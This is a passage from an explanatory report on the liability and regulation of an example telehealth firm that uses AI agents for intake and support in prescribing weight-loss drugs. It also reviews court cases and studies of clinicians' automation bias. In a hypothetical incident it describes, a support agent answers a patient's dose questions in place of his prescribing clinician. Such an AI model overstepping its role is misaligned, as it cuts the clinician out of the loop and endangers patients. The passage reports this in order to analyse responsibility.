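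A medical board could discipline the clinician for prescribing without an adequate review, even if no one has been injured. But the board would first have to learn of the case, and the patient has no reason to complain if she does not know that the drug was wrong for her.

### Dividing the fault

If the patient did develop the cancer and could prove that the drug caused it, she could sue the clinician, the firm and the company that developed the AI model.

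| Defendant | Main allegation | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | She signed without reading the answer that ruled out the drug | She reasonably relied on the summary |
| Firm | It let an untested agent decide what the clinician saw, and allowed two minutes for each request | The clinician could have opened the questionnaire |
| Model developer | Its product left out important facts, or it did not warn that this could happen | It gave warnings, and the firm wrote the instructions |

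The firm's defence is weak if its own system made the clinician's mistake likely. Someone else's failure to catch a defendant's error does not ordinarily excuse the defendant if that failure was foreseeable. The founder could also have easily prevented the omission by having the software show the clinician every answer about an excluded condition in the patient's own words. This would have protected all 24,000 patients a month, while a more careful clinician would have protected only her own. The founder should therefore bear a large share of the blame, and she may be personally liable if she was careless in setting up the agent. The case against the developer is weaker unless the patient can show a defect that the firm could not reasonably have found or corrected.

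Who pays also depends on the state's rules. Suppose a jury awarded a patient $1 million and put 50% of the fault on the clinician, 40% on the firm and 10% on the developer, but the firm had no money. The patient would get $600,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. In a state where defendants are jointly liable, she could collect the full $1 million from the clinician, who would be unable to recover the firm's $400,000 share. California applies joint liability to losses such as medical bills, but each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

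The clinician's malpractice insurance may be the patient's most reliable source of compensation, so the clinician could have to pay for the agent's error as well as her own, although she neither chose the agent nor wrote its instructions. The patient may also be able to hold the firm liable for the clinician's share, even though she is a contractor. Courts have held hospitals liable in this way when patients reasonably believed that an independent emergency physician worked for the hospital, and a patient who sees only the firm's brand could make the same argument.

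## Telehealth rules on who may own the business and who must prescribe

The five clinicians in the example firm work as contractors for a company whose only owner has no medical licence. In California, New York and Texas, that arrangement is probably unlawful even if no one prescribes anything. State law restricts who may own or control a medical practice, and it sets conditions on prescribing for a patient the clinician has never met. Federal law sets stricter conditions, but only for controlled drugs such as stimulants and opioids.

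### The bar on lay control of medicine

The corporate practice of medicine doctrine bars people and companies without a medical licence from owning a medical practice, employing physicians to treat patients or controlling clinical decisions. Most states have some version of it, but many let hospitals employ physicians. Florida has no general ban, although it licenses many clinics that laypeople own.

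The usual argument for the doctrine is that a physician with a lay employer must satisfy both the employer and the patient, but a medical board can discipline only the physician. If physicians own the practice, the people who profit from a bad clinical policy can also lose their licences. Opponents reply that physicians have financial motives too, and that a practice may need outside investors to pay for software and staff. The American Medical Association supports the doctrine. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that in June 2026 the association adopted a broad policy that reaffirmed physicians' ownership and control of their practices.

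Under the Medical Board of California's unusually detailed guidance, only physicians may choose tests and treatments, control medical records, and decide how many patients a physician must see in a given period. A management company may supply a practice with staff and administrative services, but it may not arrange, advertise or provide medical services, even if physicians own the practice. Read literally, this prohibits much of what a telehealth storefront does.

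### The usual workaround

Lay founders and investors normally get into medicine through what lawyers call the "friendly PC" model, where PC stands for professional corporation. It works like this:

1. The founder owns the storefront, which advertises and takes the patient's payment.
2. A management company supplies software, scheduling, billing and recruitment. The founder can own this company too or hire an existing one, as Gallagher did with OpenLoop.
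3. A physician who is on good terms with the management company sets up a professional corporation and owns its shares. The corporation engages the clinicians who prescribe.
4. The professional corporation signs a long contract to pay the management company for its services.
5. A second contract, often called a continuity or stock transfer agreement, restricts the physician's right to sell the shares and may let the management company choose the next owner.
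6. A licensed pharmacy fills the prescriptions.

The contracts assign all work that counts as medicine to the professional corporation, but in practice the companies around it often have most of what a person would need to prevent harm.

| | Who holds it on paper | Who often holds it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The professional corporation earns the fee for medical care | The storefront collects a single payment and passes on a share |
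| Data | The professional corporation owns the medical records | The management company hosts them, and the storefront keeps the questionnaires and messages |
| Protocol | The corporation's physicians decide when to prescribe | The management company drafts the rules and builds them into its software |
| Licence | The clinicians and the pharmacy | The clinicians and the pharmacy |

Of everything the contracts assign, only the licence has to stay with the party they assign it to. The physician who owns the professional corporation can in theory reject a protocol she thinks unsafe, but if the management company can replace her as owner, it may do so the first time she refuses.

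A California case is testing that last power. Carrington Coleman's *Wade's Health Law Highlights for May 19, 2026* (2026) reports that in *Art Center Holdings v. WCE CA Art*, a court ruled that a management company backed by private equity had practised medicine without a licence, because its continuity agreement gave it broad discretion over who owned the practice. On appeal, the state's attorney general argued that any contract allowing a management company to change the physician owner raises concerns, whether or not it affects clinical decisions. The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, asked for each arrangement to be judged on its facts instead. The attorney general's rule would be easier to apply, because a judge could read the contract without finding out who really made the decisions.

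Regulators also look at how the management company earns its fee. Dickinson Wright's *Telehealth's Weight-Loss Boom and the Corporate Practice of Medicine* warns that fees tied to patient volume or revenue resemble fee-splitting, the illegal sharing of a physician's fees with a layperson. New York prohibits management fees set as a percentage of a practice's income, while California allows them if they match the value of the services. The law firm also says regulators increasingly ask whether the management companies behind weight-loss ventures control the protocols, visit frequency and prescribing criteria.

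### Oregon's SB 951 and California's SB 351

Oregon passed the strictest of the recent laws, SB 951, in June 2025. It bars a management company and its owners and officers from holding a majority of the shares in a medical practice the company manages, or serving as the practice's directors or officers. The company also may not control the practice in fact, such as by setting physicians' schedules and pay, clinical staffing levels or clinical standards. The law limits agreements that let a management company dictate who owns the practice. Companies that existed before the law have until 2029 to comply.

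These limits would undermine the friendly PC model in telehealth, but Oregon exempted telemedicine practices with no physical location in the state where patients receive care. Legislators were worried mainly about investors buying up local clinics. A founder whose business treats Oregonians entirely online can therefore keep an arrangement that the law forbids for the owner of a Portland clinic.

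California's SB 351, which took effect in January 2026, bars private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with physicians' professional judgement, including decisions about how many patients to see. Most of its prohibitions repeat the medical board's older guidance, but the attorney general now has a statute specific to these investors and can enforce it in court.

SB 351 does not apply to a founder who has never raised outside money, because she is neither a private equity group nor a hedge fund, but the older ban on lay control still applies to her. Both states aimed their new laws at money from outside medicine, so the laws do not cover a business that needs almost no money to start, such as MEDVi, which Gallagher spent $20,000 to open.

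### When a business decision changes the dose

Eli Lilly, which sells the only FDA-approved tirzepatide drugs, Mounjaro and Zepbound, has used the ban on lay control against telehealth companies that sell compounded versions. Its case against Mochi Health has gone furthest. An affiliated practice, Mochi Medical, does the prescribing for Mochi Health. Lilly alleges that Mochi Health changed patients' doses en masse several times within a year without consulting them and without a clinical reason from a physician. Lilly also alleges that the additives mixed into the drug, such as niacinamide and glycine, depended on which pharmacy Mochi Health was using at the time. The National Law Review's *state legislatures debate strengthening corporate practice medicine limitations* quotes Lilly's claim that some of the new doses "have never been studied".

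A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the first version of the suit in October 2025, a ruling that law professor Tushnet (2025) covers in *allegedly false claims for compounded weight loss drugs*. Lilly refiled with more detail, and on 20 April 2026 the judge let most of the new version proceed, including the claim about lay control. According to Tushnet's *compounding pharmacies lose a round with Lilly on personalized medicine*, the judge held that a non-physician breaks California's medical practice law by exercising "control or discretion" over a medical practice, and that Lilly had alleged enough to show this. The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so nobody has yet proved that Mochi Health did any of it.

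In September 2026 the judge also let Lilly pursue a claim that a pharmacy had conspired in the alleged violations of California's unfair competition law, according to Mealey's *Calif. Federal Judge Trims Lilly's Conspiracy Claims In Compounded Tirzepatide Suit* (2026). She rejected a similar conspiracy claim under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue competitors for false advertising.

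Lilly's theory fits a firm run by AI agents well, because its founder could change doses for many patients at once by editing one instruction. At a company with human staff, somebody would have to carry out the change, and that person might ask which physician had ordered it.

In another of Lilly's suits, the founder of Aios, which runs a telehealth platform called Fella, allegedly did personally what the support agent did in incident B. Lilly alleged that the founder, who is not a physician, often told customers that he could help increase their doses if they contacted him or his "non-physician customer success team". In March 2026 a different judge in the same federal district dismissed the claim about lay control because Lilly had not shown how the company's lack of authorisation "in itself causes it any injury" (quoted in Tushnet, 2026, *drug makers face rocky road in making claims against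 sellers*).

The two rulings are consistent. Lilly's complaint against Mochi Health connected lay control to lost sales, since a company that controls prescribing can steer patients away from Zepbound. A competitor has to show that kind of loss, but a medical board or attorney general does not. The *Aios* ruling therefore meant only that Lilly was the wrong party to accuse the founder of practising medicine, and it did not clear him of doing so.

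### Does a prescription break the causal chain?

A storefront whose advertisements mislead patients can argue that an advertisement alone can't get anyone a drug, because a clinician has to prescribe it first. Courts disagree about whether such advertisements still meet the requirement of proximate cause, which is that a defendant's act be closely enough connected to a loss for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

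The argument succeeded in February 2026 in *Eli Lilly and Company v. Willow Health Services, Inc* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. Lilly alleged that Willow, a seller of compounded tirzepatide, had exaggerated its testing and results. Judge André Birotte ruled that the physician's decision to prescribe, rather than Willow's advertising, was the proximate cause of a patient's use of the compounded drug. He dismissed the case without letting Lilly amend its complaint again. In March, a federal judge in Ohio adopted the same reasoning in a suit by Novo Nordisk, the maker of Wegovy, against Amble Health.

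The judge in the Mochi case considered an earlier Willow ruling with the same reasoning and disagreed with it for two reasons. The first was that Lilly had alleged that Mochi Health interfered directly with prescriptions, so the physicians' decisions were not independent of the company. This distinguishes the two cases on their facts. She also thought that a patient who sees an advertisement may ask for that product by name, which contradicts *Willow* because patients can ask any telehealth company for a drug they have seen advertised.

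The Mochi ruling is more convincing. Suppose an advertisement brings in 1,000 patients and the clinicians approve 950 of them. Those 950 needed a prescription to get the drug, but they would not have asked for one without the advertisement, and the clinicians turned away only 50 people. The clinicians' judgement would seem more like the real cause if they had refused 950 and approved 50. Lilly alleged that Willow's questionnaire recommended the drug to every customer, whatever they answered. Judge Birotte recorded this allegation but did not discuss it when he ruled on causation. Tushnet similarly argues that these companies contract with doctors so that the doctors will prescribe what the company sells.

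All of these rulings concern a competitor's lost sales, and a patient who sues over an injury faces different rules. But if courts extended *Willow* to patients' lawsuits, a storefront could avoid liability for its own advertising by adding a clinician who almost never refused to prescribe.

### *Day v. OpenLoop*

A customer's lawsuit shows how responsibility can shift between the companies in this structure. Darby Day of North Carolina paid MEDVi $279.99 for a month's supply of tirzepatide tablets. He took them for more than a week, noticed no effect and stopped. In November 2025 he filed a proposed class action in federal court in Delaware, alleging that the tablets are "snake oil" because digestive enzymes break tirzepatide down before the body can absorb it. Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1* reports his allegation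 that he never consulted a clinician and gave only his medical history, height and weight.

Day sued OpenLoop and two companies that operate the pharmacy Triad Rx. He did not sue MEDVi, although he bought the tablets there and his complaint discusses it at length.

OpenLoop maintains that MEDVi controlled the marketing. According to Keeler, the company also argues in its motion to dismiss that independent clinicians decided whether to prescribe and that licensed pharmacies filled the prescriptions under their own rules. Gallagher had planned to leave compliance to OpenLoop and CareValidate.

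Each of these statements could be accurate. The ban on lay control encourages companies to divide the work this way, and a management company that admitted to directing the clinicians would be admitting to the unlawful practice of medicine. The doctrine is meant to keep one responsible professional in charge, but it also gives every company that works with her a reason to deny any influence over her.

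Day's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) challenges the division between the business and the prescribers by examining who runs the companies. OpenLoop's chief executive is Jon Lensing. The prescriptions come from OpenLoop Healthcare Partners, a professional corporation that shares OpenLoop's headquarters and has his father, Dale Lensing, among its officers. State filings for one of the two pharmacy companies list Jon Lensing as an officer or agent. OpenLoop's website also advertises the clinicians' jobs. One advertisement makes clinicians responsible for diagnosis and treatment "within … organization policies and procedures". In another, a nurse is expected to meet "productivity targets".

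This evidence suggests common control but does not prove that anyone told a clinician what to prescribe. Family members can run separate companies properly, and hospitals set productivity targets too. Emails about a particular protocol would be much stronger evidence, but Day can demand them only if the case survives the motion to dismiss.

Day's main claim is under RICO, a 1970 federal law against organised crime. RICO suits a case against a business split among several companies because a plaintiff can treat them as one "enterprise". But Day must prove a pattern of crimes, in this case fraud, and fraud requires intent. The defendants reply that compounding is legal, that no law requires FDA approval of a compounded tablet, and that Day has not suffered an injury that RICO covers. His lawyers planned to respond in March 2026, and no ruling on the motion appears to have followed by early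 December.

The complaint also shows how hard it can be for a customer to identify the person in charge. When Day's lawyers filed it, the only public information they could find about who owned or managed MEDVi was the address of its registered agent. The Times profile that made Gallagher famous came out more than four months later.

### How a clinician takes on a patient online

A clinician needs a relationship with a patient before prescribing, whoever owns the practice. Traditionally, the relationship begins when the clinician agrees to diagnose or treat the patient, and from then on the clinician's duty of care includes reasonable follow-up. Sending a questionnaire to a storefront's AI agent probably does not create a relationship with any clinician. The relationship begins at the latest when a clinician decides whether to grant the patient's request.

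The man in incident B already had such a relationship with the clinician who first prescribed his semaglutide, and she would have been the right person to ask about his dose. The founder had in effect cut her off from her patient, because the firm's software sent his message to the support agent and she never learned that he had a question.

States disagree about whether a clinician can begin the relationship through an asynchronous visit, in which she only reviews a questionnaire.

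| Jurisdiction | Is a questionnaire enough? |
|---|---|
| California | Yes, if the review meets the standard of care |
| Texas | A clinician may work asynchronously if she uses relevant images or medical records |
| Arkansas | No, an internet questionnaire alone does not create the relationship |
| Great Britain | No, not for weight-loss drugs from online pharmacies |

California requires "an appropriate prior examination and a medical indication" before a clinician prescribes. Since 2020 its statute has stated that the examination can be a questionnaire, with no live conversation, as long as the clinician meets the standard of care. The example firm may therefore prescribe from questionnaires, though not necessarily as quickly as it does. It is doubtful that a questionnaire counts as an examination if the clinician never opens it, as in incident C.

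The Federation of State Medical Boards takes a position between California's and Arkansas's. Under its 2022 telemedicine policy, prescribing based solely on an online questionnaire, without an appropriate evaluation, falls below the standard of care.

Since February 2025, Britain's pharmacy regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, has told online pharmacies in its guidance to verify a patient's weight, height or body mass index independently before supplying a weight-loss drug, rather than rely on a questionnaire. They can do this by video call or from medical records, for example. This would help catch the false weights that customers say they entered on MEDVi's platform. It would not have prevented the error in incident C, because that patient gave accurate information, which the agent left out.

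A clinician must also hold a licence, or some other authorisation, in the state where the patient is during the visit. An interstate compact helps physicians get licensed faster in more than 40 states, but each state still issues its own licence. The professional corporation OpenLoop Healthcare Partners has registered to do business in at least 43 states, according to Day's complaint, but registration does not license its clinicians to treat patients in those states.

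Software can handle these differences well. The example firm could program its system to send each patient to a clinician with the right licence and to book a video call wherever a questionnaire is not enough. About 1% of Americans live in Arkansas, so the firm might receive 240 requests a month from there. Ten-minute calls would take 40 hours, or one extra working day a month for each of the five clinicians. Any founder who wanted to comply with Arkansas law could afford to pay for that time. If she instead applied one state's lenient rule everywhere, the clinicians would risk their licences, perhaps without noticing.

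### The Ryan Haight Act and controlled drugs

Federal law is stricter about controlled drugs. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 requires a clinician to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet, unless one of seven telemedicine exceptions applies. The act is named after an 18-year-old who died of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. He had bought it from an online pharmacy, and the doctor who prescribed it had never examined him in person.

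Since March 2020, temporary rules have largely suspended that requirement. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the federal health department have extended them four times, most recently through 31 December 2026, as the DEA (2025) announced. Under the version in force in December 2026, a clinician with a DEA registration can prescribe controlled drugs in Schedules II to V remotely. Schedule II covers the prescribable drugs with the highest potential for abuse, such as Adderall. The clinician must speak to the patient live, normally by video, so a questionnaire alone is not enough.

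A permanent system will begin on 1 January 2027. According to the DEA (2026), most qualified clinicians will be able to apply for a special registration covering Schedules III to V. Certain specialists, including psychiatrists and hospice physicians, will be able to apply for an advanced registration that adds Schedule II. *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026) lists drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), anxiety, insomnia, pain and opioid addiction among those covered. Clinicians will have to check state databases for patients' earlier prescriptions for controlled drugs. One form of the temporary authority will continue until 15 August 2027 to give clinicians time to register.

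In January 2025 the DEA proposed a separate registration for telemedicine platforms, which would have given the company a federal authorisation that it could lose. This part of the proposal would have mattered most to founders, but the final rule, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), states that the agency is no longer pursuing it "at this time". The new registrations are for individual clinicians, so the company that recruits them, sends them patients and sets their pay does not need one.

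None of these rules applies to semaglutide or tirzepatide, because neither is a controlled drug. The government controls drugs based on their potential for abuse and dependence, so a drug that is dangerous in other ways may not be controlled. A clinician must have a live conversation with a patient before prescribing the sleeping pill Ambien online, but in California she can prescribe semaglutide after reading a form.

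### Done Global

Done Global sold subscriptions for online ADHD treatment. Its founder and chief executive, Ruthia He, is the clearest example of a non-clinician founder convicted over a telehealth company's clinical policy.

Federal agents arrested He and the company's clinical president, David Brody, in June 2024. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Founder of telehealth startup Done convicted in Adderall fraud scheme*, this was the first federal prosecution of a telehealth company's alleged drug distribution. Prosecutors described the way the company had set up its service as the means of the crime. They alleged that Done:

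- limited first appointments to less than 30 minutes
- restricted the information its prescribers could see
- told prescribers to give patients stimulants even if they did not qualify
- generated a refill request automatically each month for patients who chose that option
- paid prescribers by the number of patients with prescriptions and nothing for follow-up visits

Prosecutors also quoted a company document about using pay to "dis-encourage follow-up". They said both executives continued after learning that some members had overdosed and died.

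In November 2025 a San Francisco jury convicted the founder and Brody of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs, four counts of distribution and a conspiracy related to healthcare fraud. It also convicted the founder of conspiring to obstruct justice. In July 2026 she received six years in prison and a $1 million fine. The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026) states that the scheme distributed more than 37 million Adderall pills and defrauded insurers of over $12 million, and that she spent over $40 million on social media advertisements to deceive the public. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Telehealth ex-CEO sentenced in Adderall fraud case* reports that Brody received two years in prison and a $1 million fine.

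Done Global's founder never signed a prescription. She received three times the prison sentence of the clinical president, though she had also obstructed the investigation. ArentFox Schiff's *Done Global Founder and Clinical President Sentenced for $90 Million Adderall Distribution* repeats the government's description of her methods as technology, pay structure and "clinical workflows". She had designed the clinicians' working conditions, and their licences and signatures did not protect her.

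The founder of the example firm also limits her clinicians' time, to two minutes rather than 30, and her intake agent restricts what most of them read. She would still be much harder to convict. Semaglutide is not a controlled drug, so distributing it is not a drug-trafficking offence. Prosecutors in the Done case also had to prove that the defendants knew what they were doing, and could draw on internal documents and a human workforce to do so. The omission in incident C was an accident, and the founder did not know about it.

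Federal law has a weaker rule for ordinary prescription drugs. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, dispensing one without a valid prescription makes it misbranded. In *United States v. Smith* (2009), a case about an online pharmacy, the Eighth Circuit understood a prescription to mean a genuine order for a real patient who needs the drug, made after a licensed doctor has in some way examined or consulted with the patient. If a founder let her software approve requests under a clinician's name, the orders would fail that test, and prosecutors could charge her under the Park doctrine without proving that she knew of the violation. Incident C is less clear because a licensed clinician did make a decision, however hurried, and a court would probably regard her order as a bad prescription rather than no prescription.

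### What the founder of the example firm controls

In the strict states, the founder would need a professional corporation between her company and the clinicians, but little else would change. She would still own the storefront. She would also run the management layer in practice, because her agents handle intake and support and her contracts set the pace.

| What matters to the patient | Who controls it in fact | Rule that reaches that person |
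|---|---|---|
| Two minutes per request | The founder | The ban on lay control |
| What the summary contains | The founder, through the intake agent | The ban on lay control, and California's rule on internet prescribing |
| Answers to questions about doses | The founder, through the support agent | The ban on unlicensed practice |
| The decision to prescribe | The clinician | Licensing and malpractice law |
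| The quality of the drug | The pharmacy | Pharmacy and drug law |

The pace she sets is the decision most open to legal challenge. The Medical Board of California lets only physicians decide how many patients a physician must see, and she, a layperson, makes that decision for them by requiring 240 decisions a day. She could reply that she only offers the work and that each contractor is free to take fewer cases. This would be credible if some contractors did so and kept their contracts.

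The founder's control over the summaries is easier to overlook because it looks like software design. She wrote the agent's instructions alone, so she decided what a clinician would normally learn about a patient. If the physician who owned the professional corporation had written the list of conditions that rule out semaglutide, tested the agent against it and had the power to stop the agent, the founder would be providing a tool for the physician's medical practice. Dickinson Wright's account of regulators' concerns suggests that they would look at who had this kind of control in practice, regardless of the contracts' terms.

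California also forbids any "person or entity" from prescribing a drug over the internet for delivery in the state without an appropriate prior examination, or causing someone else to do so. Each violation can cost $25,000, and the rule does not mention intent. The founder does not prescribe, but a prosecutor could argue that she caused the prescription in incident C by building a process in which clinicians rarely opened the questionnaire. Her defence would be that the clinician could have opened it with one click, but no well-known case settles whether that is enough.

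The patients in incidents B and C are unlikely to discover any of these violations because they cannot see the contracts, the quota or the agent's instructions. Competitors can investigate but must prove a loss of their own, as Lilly found in *Aios*. The state's medical board and attorney general can demand the documents, but they usually need a complaint before they know which company to ask.

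## Whether human review catches errors

Lawmakers who require a clinician to sign each prescription assume that she will notice errors. In incident C, the clinician missed the error because the agent had left the mother's cancer out of the summary. Researchers have run many experiments on how well people check AI output, including several recent ones with clinicians.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, in which users either act on bad advice or overlook problems that the system fails to flag. Incident C was of the second kind, since the agent recommended nothing and omitted a fact. Most of the experiments test bad advice, which is probably easier to catch than an omission.

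### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects physicians from errors in AI recommendations. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Between June and August 2025, each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

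These scores average all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably about twice as large. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but the errors still lowered the physicians' scores after 20 hours of training.

Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

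Showing reviewers the AI's reasons may not help them catch its errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate even with visual explanations attached. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found that supporting sources can make reviewers' judgments worse. In that study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

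In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the cited sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and because the researchers did not assign the sources at random, harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, an intake summary that quotes the patient's own words would also look well supported, even if the agent had left out the patient's most important answer.

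Withholding unreliable output can also lead to errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 259 clinicians to see inaccurate AI predictions or to work with a system that withheld them. Withholding the predictions restored some of the accuracy the clinicians had lost, but they then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment, possibly because they took the absence of a prediction as reassurance. Clinicians may be similarly reassured when a summary mentions no family history.

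### When people and AI do better together

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists each read lung samples with and without AI help. The AI multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about two and a half, and accuracy fell in only 32 of 5,264 readings.

However, the trial gives little evidence that the pathologists caught the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong in 120 readings, and in 93 of them the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also made an incorrect diagnosis without the AI. The results were good mainly because the AI was wrong only 2.3% of the time.

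*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who received the AI's opinion before giving their own with clinicians who received it afterward. According to *AI Consilium*, both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. If that result holds generally, human review raises a firm's costs without improving accuracy.

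Reviewers can also reduce accuracy by rejecting good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists who on average gained nothing from an AI model that outperformed most of them, because they gave its output too little weight. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial of 50 physicians. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

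These comparisons are a reason to doubt that human approval always makes AI safer, but they don't justify removing the clinician from the example firm. They measure average accuracy on cases where the AI received the relevant facts, while a prescriber also has to notice when a fact is missing or a patient has given a false weight.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports the study closest to the firm's intake process, a trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients for specialist consultations. The researchers looked for signs that physicians had adopted the chatbot's assessments and found none. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. But these physicians also saw the patients themselves, so a fact the chatbot missed could still come up in conversation.

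How the reviewer works with the AI also seems to matter. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the AI finished its part and handed over the result. The example firm uses the second arrangement.

Review of dictated medical notes has been more successful. *For the record* reports that it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a separate simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note, more than twice the time the firm's clinicians have for a whole request. *For the record* also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot because the editor has to notice what is missing, though a clinician editing a note of her own consultation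 can at least remember what the patient said.

So reviewers are most likely to catch errors when they can check the AI's output against something else, such as a tissue sample, a patient in the room or their own memory. The firm's clinicians can check it against the full questionnaire, but only if they open it.

### How consistently current models get easy things right

All this would matter less if the intake agent almost never made a mistake. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when success required answering a question and its close variants correctly on every repeated try.

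An agent that summarises written forms should do better than this, because the researchers kept only questions based on ones that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But the gap between the two scores suggests that a test may not show how well an agent handles different wording. An agent that correctly reports "mother had medullary thyroid carcinoma" in a test may still omit "mum had a thyroid cancer, the medullary kind" a week later.

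Rare errors are also hard for reviewers to catch. If the agent leaves out something important in one summary in 1,000, a clinician who decides 240 requests a day will see such an omission about once every four working days, after roughly a thousand good summaries. She may never have learned that the previous bad summary was bad.

### Review at volume

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 12.5 minutes for each case and still followed bad advice. Reviewers at companies sometimes have far less time.

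In a class action against the US health insurer Cigna, the *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that company doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. An algorithm had picked out treatments that did not match preset criteria, and the doctors allegedly signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Cigna denies that its process was improper.

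Figures on how long prescribers spend on asynchronous visits are scarce. Some of the most detailed come from disciplinary cases in Britain, where pharmacists can qualify to prescribe. In July 2024 a committee of the General Pharmaceutical Council (2024) struck off Naureen Walji, who had approved about 35,800 prescriptions for an online pharmacy, UK Meds, in less than a year, relying mainly on questionnaires. All the prescriptions were for high-risk drugs or drugs that need monitoring. The committee's log includes the time of each approval, to the minute. According to P3pharmacy's *'Dishonest' online pharmacist who issued prescriptions in under a minute struck off*, she once approved 39 prescriptions in 13 minutes, an average of 20 seconds each.

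One of Walji's patients had a history of opioid dependence and suicidal thoughts and had already obtained drugs from UK Meds eight times. In May 2019 she approved 100 tablets of dihydrocodeine, an opioid, for him. Four days later he died from a mixture of drugs and alcohol, and she accepted that her actions had contributed to his death.

She approved prescriptions hastily even when she was not paid for each one. UK Meds paid her £2.50 for every patient she assessed, whether or not she approved the request. A later employer, Medexpress, paid her a salary, yet she processed 78% of her prescriptions there in under a minute and admitted that she had not read every questionnaire. The committee found that she had put financial gain, pleasing her employer, or both ahead of patients' safety. A founder who stops paying for each approval removes one reason to rush, but a clinician may still rush to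 keep her job.

Another UK Meds prescriber, Shahid Hussain, reviewed requests that software had already marked green, amber or red according to the patient's answers, with green meaning acceptable. The General Pharmaceutical Council (2025) found that he had approved about 36,300 prescriptions in six months. He chose his clinical justification from a drop-down list and could not look up the details of prescriptions he had already approved. He approved amitriptyline, a sedating antidepressant, for a man who had entered his diagnosis as "can use". Nobody had audited the pharmacy's work with the service. The council's committee suspended him for three months.

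An inspector testified in Hussain's case that there was no benchmark for how long a prescriber should take to review a questionnaire. She expected it to take less time than the average consultation with a British family doctor, which lasts 12 minutes. In 2025 the regulator told online services to give patients and prescribers a way to communicate with each other, according to the General Pharmaceutical Council's *Survey on guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025).

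Each clinician in the example firm decides 4,800 requests a month, and disciplinary cases show that this workload is realistic. Walji approved about 5,400 a month at Medexpress, and Hussain approved about 6,000 a month at UK Meds while also running a pharmacy. Disciplinary cases show the worst practice rather than the average.

### How many errors the example firm's clinicians would miss

Suppose that in 2% of the firm's 24,000 monthly requests, the patient has a condition that rules out the drug but does not appear in the summary. The agent may have omitted it, or the patient may have concealed it. The clinicians need to catch these 480 requests each month. If they catch 90% of them, 48 patients get a drug they should not have, compared with 336 if they catch 30%.

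All three rates are assumptions. The lower catch rate is at least plausible, since the physicians in Chanda's study kept their own correct answer only 35% of the time when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. The pathologists avoided the AI's wrong diagnosis in 27 of 120 readings (23%). These figures are only a rough guide because they measure how often doctors resisted bad advice, not how often they could find a missing fact.

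The catch rate also depends on where the problem is. A clinician who reads only summaries will catch none of the agent's omissions, however carefully she reads. She could find them by opening the questionnaire, but it would not show her that a reported weight was false.

More thorough review takes more people. The table uses the fee of $10 per request assumed earlier.

| Minutes per request | Clinician hours a month | Full-time clinicians needed | Clinician's hourly pay |
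|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 5 | $300 |
| 6 | 2,400 | 15 | $100 |
| 12 | 4,800 | 30 | $50 |

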